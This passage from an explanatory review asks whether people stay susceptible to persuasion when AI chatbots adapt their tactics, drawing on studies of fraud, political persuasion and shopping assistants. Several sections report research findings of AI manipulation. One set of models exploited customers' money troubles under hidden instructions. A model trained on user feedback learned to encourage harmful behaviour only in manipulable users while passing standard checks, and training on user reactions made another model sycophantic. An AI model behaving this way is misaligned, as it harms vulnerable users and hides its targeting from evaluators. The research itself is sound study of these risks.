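In the study of the LLMimic tutorial, Fan and colleagues found that people with more "persuasion experience" were more likely to do what the chatbot urged, but this is not evidence that past fraud victims are easier to persuade. The odds of complying were 22% higher for each extra point on the 7-point experience scale (odds ratio 1.22, interval 1.04 to 1.44), so someone at the top of the scale would have about 3.3 times the odds of someone at the bottom.

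But the question in the study's appendix is about how often people take part in negotiation, marketing, sales and similar activities in their work or studies. It therefore measures practice at persuading others, not whether anyone had ever deceived them.

The result bears on Friestad and Wright's idea that people use the same knowledge as persuaders and as targets. If selling taught people to resist a sales pitch, those with more practice at selling should have been harder to persuade, but they weren't. They may have sympathized with a fellow salesperson, or been more willing to spend imaginary money. Giving in also wasn't always a mistake, since one of the three chatbots was raising money for a real charity.

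Fan and colleagues also asked people to identify the three most common persuasion strategies. The expected answer was appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, and 61% chose it. Those people were not reliably harder to persuade than the rest (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.46 to 1.37), but one multiple-choice question is a poor measure of persuasion knowledge.

### A week of messages from a person and an AI

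Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the trust-building stage of a romance scam. For seven days, 22 people messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not real scammers. All the conversations were platonic.

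Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, and at the end of the week they rated it more trustworthy than the human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About 46% installed the one the AI suggested, compared with 18% for the human. Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all decided it was a person. When the AI forgot someone's name, they accepted its excuse that it was forgetful.

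The difference in installations is uncertain. The percentages amount to about 10 of the 22 participants installing the AI's app and 4 installing the human's. Each participant got both requests, so by a standard test for paired choices, the difference would be statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The apps were also different. The human recommended a puzzle and the AI a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful.

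Both partners followed the same kind of scam playbook, so anyone who knew romance scam tactics could have recognized them in either. But 22 people are far too few to show whether earlier fraud victims resisted better or worse than the others. Installing a free app also involves much less risk than sending a stranger money.

### Missing records and experiments

ConsumerAffairs notes that there are no reliable national statistics on how often criminals target past victims again. Official tables from the ONS, Britain's statistics office, do include the share of fraud victims in England and Wales who were victimized more than once. But researchers can't distinguish between the four explanations using a repeat rate alone. They would also need to know how many fraudulent offers each person received, including the ones they ignored.

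Public collections of long scam conversations are also rare and usually cover only one type of scam, as Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) note in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams*. They have released a collection covering eight types, but some of its conversations are AI-assisted simulations. To study learning, researchers would need several conversations with the same person, ideally from before and after a loss.

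A useful study would measure people's traits, loneliness and debts before any fraud, then follow them for several years. With participants' permission, the researchers could count suspicious calls and messages automatically and check losses against bank records, so the results wouldn't depend on who admits a loss. They could then see whether victims became less likely to accept any one offer, even if they received more offers.

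Researchers could answer a different part of the question with chatbot experiments that expose everyone to the same number of persuasion attempts. They could recruit verified victims of investment, lottery and romance fraud, along with non-victims of similar age, income and experience with computers. The chatbot would either give each person honest shopping advice or steer them, as in the proposed comparison of age groups. If past victims followed the steering more often than non-victims but accepted honest advice equally often, that would suggest a vulnerability that can't be explained by their being on criminals' lists.

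To test whether fraud victims can use what they learn against an AI, researchers could explain to a randomly chosen half which tactics the original fraudster had used. A month later, a chatbot would try some of the same tactics on both groups. If the explanation reduced the share who gave in from 15% to 10%, as in the worked example, the study would need nearly 700 victims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

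## Do the same people stay susceptible when the persuader adapts?

Banks, families and regulators would like to know who is easiest to persuade, so that they can protect those people first. A susceptibility profile is useful for this only if the same people stay susceptible when the persuader changes its approach. A chatbot can drop a tactic that isn't working on someone and try another, so a person who has learned to recognize urgency as a tactic may be no safer than someone who hasn't.

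### Is persuadability a general trait?

Janis and Hovland (1959), in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, distinguished general, or "unbound", persuadability from susceptibility that is bound to some feature of the message or its setting. Someone may be persuaded by appeals to fear but not by statistics, by experts but not by friends, or by a speech but not by a newspaper. Janis and Hovland imagined a separate equation for each kind of message that would use people's traits to predict how much it would persuade them. A general trait would have a sizable weight in every equation, while a bound trait would have weight in only some.

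The evidence is mixed on whether susceptibility to persuasion is a general trait. Janis and Hovland noted that research in areas as different as group dynamics, psychotherapy and hypnosis had converged on a few basic factors in how people respond to influence, which would fit a general trait. But victims of investment fraud and victims of lottery fraud have nearly opposite profiles, which looks more like two separate weaknesses, each tied to one kind of fraud.

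Research on political messages suggests that most groups of people respond about equally. Velez and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck on 59 experiments in which political advertisements had small effects "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver".

AI's lead over human persuaders was also fairly even across groups of people. In their experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used 14 characteristics to divide the people being persuaded into 49 overlapping groups. AI was reliably more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the groups, by 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points. The lead was larger among people who had agreed less with the policy at the start and among those who knew less about the issue. No other characteristic reliably affected its size. However, the lead doesn't measure how persuadable a group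 was, because a group that was hard for anyone to persuade could still show an average lead.

Groups can also respond alike on average while the people in them differ. Suppose half of young people and half of old people give in only to flattery, and the rest only to evidence. Each tactic would then work equally well on both age groups, but on only half the people in each.

In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) repeatedly exposed the same people to several tactics and estimated each tactic's effect on each person. The effects differed widely between people. Appeals to authority and to consensus both worked on average, but their estimated effects were negative for many participants, according to a passage quoted in lukasvermeer.nl's *Pitching The Perfect Product Is Not Enough* (2012).

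Estimates for individuals are noisy, so some would be negative by chance. But the pattern held in a second experiment with three weekly sessions, and Kaptein and Eckles concluded that passing moods couldn't explain it. Personality measures such as need for cognition explained only a small part of the differences.

### How adaptation can reorder people

Suppose two shoppers, Ana and Ben, have different weak spots. The table gives invented figures for how often each buys what a chatbot recommends.

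| Tactic | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, such as "only two left" | 10% | 35% |
| Evidence, such as test results | 40% | 15% |
| Whichever works better on that person | 40% | 35% |

Ben is more vulnerable than Ana if the chatbot uses only urgency, but if it uses whichever tactic works better on each shopper, Ana is more vulnerable, by 40% to 35%, even though neither of them has changed. Ana may even know more about persuasion than Ben, having learned to ignore countdown clocks on travel sites, but that knowledge doesn't help her with a one-sided set of test results.

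Averaged over the two tactics, Ana and Ben each give in 25% of the time, so neither is more persuadable in general. They differ only in how each of them responds to each tactic. We can define stability as the share of variation that is due to the person:

stability = variation between people ÷ (variation between people + variation from the pairing of person and tactic)

The formula leaves out differences in how well the tactics work on average, because a tactic that works better on everyone doesn't change how people rank. For Ana and Ben, stability is zero. If Ben instead gave in to urgency 30% of the time and to evidence 60%, he would be 20 percentage points more susceptible than Ana whichever tactic the chatbot used, and stability would be 100%.

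In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, which group was more susceptible depended on whether the persuasion was hidden or open. Hidden persuasion moved opponents of universal basic income more than supporters (0.057 standard deviations compared with 0.022), while one open conversation moved supporters more (0.42 compared with 0.22). This reversal may not mean that the groups were susceptible to different approaches, because arguments for basic income were easier to slip into the hidden conversations than arguments against it, so opponents heard more arguments. Velez and colleagues also made these comparisons only after seeing the data. Still, a profile based on the hidden persuasion would have wrongly predicted that the open conversation would move opponents more.

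In most populations, stability is presumably somewhere between 0% and 100%. Suppose it is 50%, meaning that general persuadability accounts for half of the differences between people when the persuader has only one tactic. Suppose also that the persuader always finds the tactic that works best on each person, that susceptibility to each tactic follows a bell curve, and that people's particular weak spots are unrelated to one another. General persuadability then accounts for about 59% of the differences when the persuader can choose between two tactics, and about 73% when it can choose among eight.

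Profiles are still useful when the persuader adapts, but resistance to any single tactic becomes a worse guide to who will give in, because the persuader can usually switch to another. General persuadability becomes a better guide, since almost everyone is susceptible to at least one of eight tactics and people differ mainly in how hard they are to persuade overall. Real chatbots may fall well short of an ideal persuader because they have to find out what works on each person.

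### Adapting during a conversation

One way to find out is to watch how the person responds. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* summarizes a study of management consultants who used a large language model to recommend business decisions. When they tried to check its output, it responded with more persuasion, appealing to their logic, trust and emotions and producing large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for.

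If this is typical, people who question a chatbot get more persuasion than people who accept its first answer, and may lose some of the benefit of being careful. But questioning an answer also invites the model to defend it, and whether a long defense helps or harms the person may depend on whether the answer was right.

AI seems to persuade people more when it can respond to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could include many more arguments than a 200-word message, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference.

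*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests switching tactics more directly. In its second experiment, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Researchers told some models to use one of seven strategies, such as stirring up emotion or getting people to think about how they would regret not acting. They let others choose among all seven as the conversation went on.

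Models that could choose their strategy increased signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy and 16.2 for the worst. If most people were especially susceptible to one strategy and the models could identify it, we would expect a bigger advantage. But the models may have been poor at identifying it. Conversations averaged only about five exchanges, which left little time for trial and error.

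### Adapting to a known profile

A persuader that already has information about its target could skip the trial and error. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of personalizing a chatbot. Some versions were given the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Others also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and political party, either in training or to choose replies. The table compares the average gain in persuasion from personalization with the gains from other changes.

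| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| System for choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| System for choosing the most persuasive reply, leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |

No method of personalization increased persuasion by more than 1 percentage point. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personalization added about as much as one or two more claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

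The comparison probably understates how much chatbots gain from adapting to people. Even the chatbots without personalization could read everything the person typed, and many people presumably gave their opinion and reasons early on. The experiments therefore measured only how much chatbots gained from having such information in advance.

Some other experiments found clearer gains. In a 2024 experiment by Matz and others, described by Akbulut and colleagues, ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles. These messages influenced people more than generic ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* that GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. But they also cite a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts in which tailoring political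 messages made them little more persuasive.

The topic may matter too. Velez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tappin and others in which even randomly chosen messages changed opinions on universal basic income, but opinions on an immigration policy clearly changed only when the researchers targeted the messages.

People may differ in which tactics persuade them even if personalization adds little. Kaptein and Eckles found large differences of this kind, but personality explained little of them. So a persuader that has Ana's age and how she votes may still fail to predict that evidence persuades her. A record of which pitches had led her to buy could help more, and a shopping assistant could easily keep one. The chatbots in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had no such record.

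AI's persuasive advantage over human experts seemed to come from the number of claims it made. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be partly because more claims give people a better chance of meeting an argument that suits them. If so, a chatbot that supplies enough information could persuade people with different weak spots without knowing what those are or changing its approach.

### Weaknesses that users reveal

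Users sometimes mention their own weaknesses to a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday situations. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and said money was extremely tight. The model always recommended the refund until it was given the hidden instruction. It then strongly suggested the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

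Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden choice, and 12 of those used the customer's distress or money problems to do it. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden choice in at most 2.1% of its replies.

To measure this targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared each customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money wasn't an issue. The instruction increased how often the nine open models used a customer's situation to persuade them, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those with plenty. It was 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who had nobody to talk to were no more exposed than those with friends and family. The models used professed ignorance in this way less often than professed expertise, perhaps because customers who claim expertise are easy to flatter.

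*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) reports similar behavior with simulated targets. When models had information about a target's vulnerabilities, they scored 1.80 out of 2 for manipulative emotional appeals to emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 for such appeals to resilient ones.

Neither study measured how real people responded, so the studies show whom the models would target but not who would give in. If models do target people in this way, the most exposed will be those who reveal a weakness during the conversation. Someone may be short of money one month and comfortable the next, or mention money trouble to one chatbot but not another, so a profile drawn up a year earlier could easily miss that they are exposed.

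### Learning which users to manipulate

A model could also learn to target people without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most rewarded the chatbot for good advice, but a few rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behavior.

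The model learned to encourage only the users who were open to manipulation, even when they made up just 2% of users, and kept giving the others appropriate advice. It distinguished between the two groups using clues in their background. Some clues were obvious, such as hints that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the results held without the obvious clues. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

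A model like this would keep the same people susceptible by concentrating its manipulation on them. But Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users as two recognizably different groups, and real people may be harder to sort.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what a model learns when it mostly can't tell users apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 Reddit posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong, without revealing the verdict other Reddit users had reached.

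Before this training, the model sided with about 34% of the posters whom Reddit had judged to be at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty barely reduced this effect. Training with validation-seekers increased the model's support for at-fault posters by about 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by about 13 when they made no request, a difference that could be due to chance.

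When the researchers told the model each user's goal during training, it instead learned to target users according to that goal. It sided with at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to side with at-fault posters who had other goals.

So a model's effect on different people depends partly on how well it can tell them apart. If it can't, someone who wants frank advice may get more flattery because other users enjoyed it. As chatbots remember more about each user, they may stop spreading flattery among everyone and concentrate it on the smaller group who want it. But Zhang and colleagues measured the model's answers, and a poster may not believe a flattering one.

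### Trust in AI as a predictor

Trust in AI could predict susceptibility even when a chatbot changes tactics, since trust is an attitude toward the persuader more than toward any particular argument. In the experiment with trick problems, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to consult a chatbot and to follow its wrong answers. But relying on a chatbot to solve a puzzle is different from letting it change one's political views.

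The evidence on political views is too imprecise to show whether people who trust a service are more susceptible to it. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion moved people who already trusted the service by 0.060 standard deviations and other people by 0.021. The difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations, where positive values mean a larger effect on people who trusted the service. Trust might have made no difference, or the effect on trusting people might have been several times as large as on others.

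Trust can also change with use, so it would help to measure it repeatedly. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) contains data on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large. Before each conversation, they answered questions about their trust in language models, need for cognition and personality. Afterward, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a related charity.

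With these data, researchers can check whether the same people report changing their minds in the first week and in the fourth. They can also check whether a rise in someone's trust comes before a larger change of opinion. Carrillo and colleagues describe the data but don't test either possibility.

The data can't measure stability as defined above, because each person kept the same model and topic for all four weeks. Someone who changed their mind every week might be persuadable in general, or might just be open to what Claude says about climate change. The researchers also didn't vary the tactics. They told the models to point out flaws in people's arguments, and gave the participants prompts for challenging the models. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered were in the final data, and those who disliked talking to a chatbot were probably more likely to drop out.

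### Changing minds and getting signatures

Who counts as susceptible also depends on what the persuader wants. In their two petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people came to support a petition and whether they signed it. Conversations with AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight sets of instructions in the second. Supplying information about the issue changed attitudes the most but got the fewest signatures.

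These correlations are imprecise because they come from few conditions. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

In an exploratory analysis, the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who had. A check suggested that this pattern didn't arise just because supporters had no room left on the scale to become more supportive.

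A campaign to change minds would therefore find its easiest targets in a different group from a campaign to collect signatures. Signing doesn't make the supporters gullible, since they may have needed only a reminder to act on a view they already held. Similarly, a chatbot selling a coat might need different tactics to convince someone that the coat is good than to get someone who already likes it to buy it.

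### An experiment to measure stability

To measure whether susceptibility is stable, researchers would have to expose the same people to several tactics, each more than once. If Ana met each tactic only once and gave in to evidence but not to urgency, she might be more susceptible to evidence, or she might just have needed the product in that pitch. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, gave 120 people responses from AI that used several tactics and concluded that susceptibility isn't necessarily fixed. However, they report averages for each tactic, not whether the same people gave in to each one.

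A better experiment could give volunteers a shopping assistant that steered them toward a slightly inferior product once a week for eight weeks. It would use each of four tactics twice, in random order. The tactics would be flattery, urgency, one-sided evidence and playing down the alternatives. The product and the model behind the assistant would change every week, so that a weakness for one chatbot wasn't mistaken for a weakness for one tactic. As in the other proposed experiments, the assistant would also make some honest recommendations, and nobody would learn which were honest until the end.

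The researchers could then calculate stability by dividing the correlation between people's responses to different tactics by the correlation between their responses to the same tactic in different weeks. General persuadability raises both correlations, while susceptibility to a particular tactic raises only the same-tactic correlation.

For example, suppose people give in 25% of the time on average, and that general persuadability and particular weak spots each cause that chance to vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlations would be about 0.11 and 0.05, so stability would be 50%. Both correlations are small because chance has a large effect on any single purchase. By a rough calculation, the study would need about 1,000 people to complete all eight weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the correlations.

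Afterward, the researchers could randomly assign the volunteers to different persuaders. One chatbot would keep to a single tactic, another would use whichever tactic had worked best on each volunteer in the first eight weeks, and a third could adapt freely. If the people who had resisted best in the first eight weeks also resisted the adaptive chatbots best, a susceptibility profile would be useful. Another group would face human salespeople using the same four tactics, to show whether people's susceptibility ranking changes when the persuader is human.

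Before any of this, the researchers should test how much each volunteer knows about each of the four tactics. If knowing about urgency protects people only against urgency, a chatbot can get around it by switching tactics. Switching will help the chatbot much less if knowing about urgency also helps people resist tactics they know nothing about.
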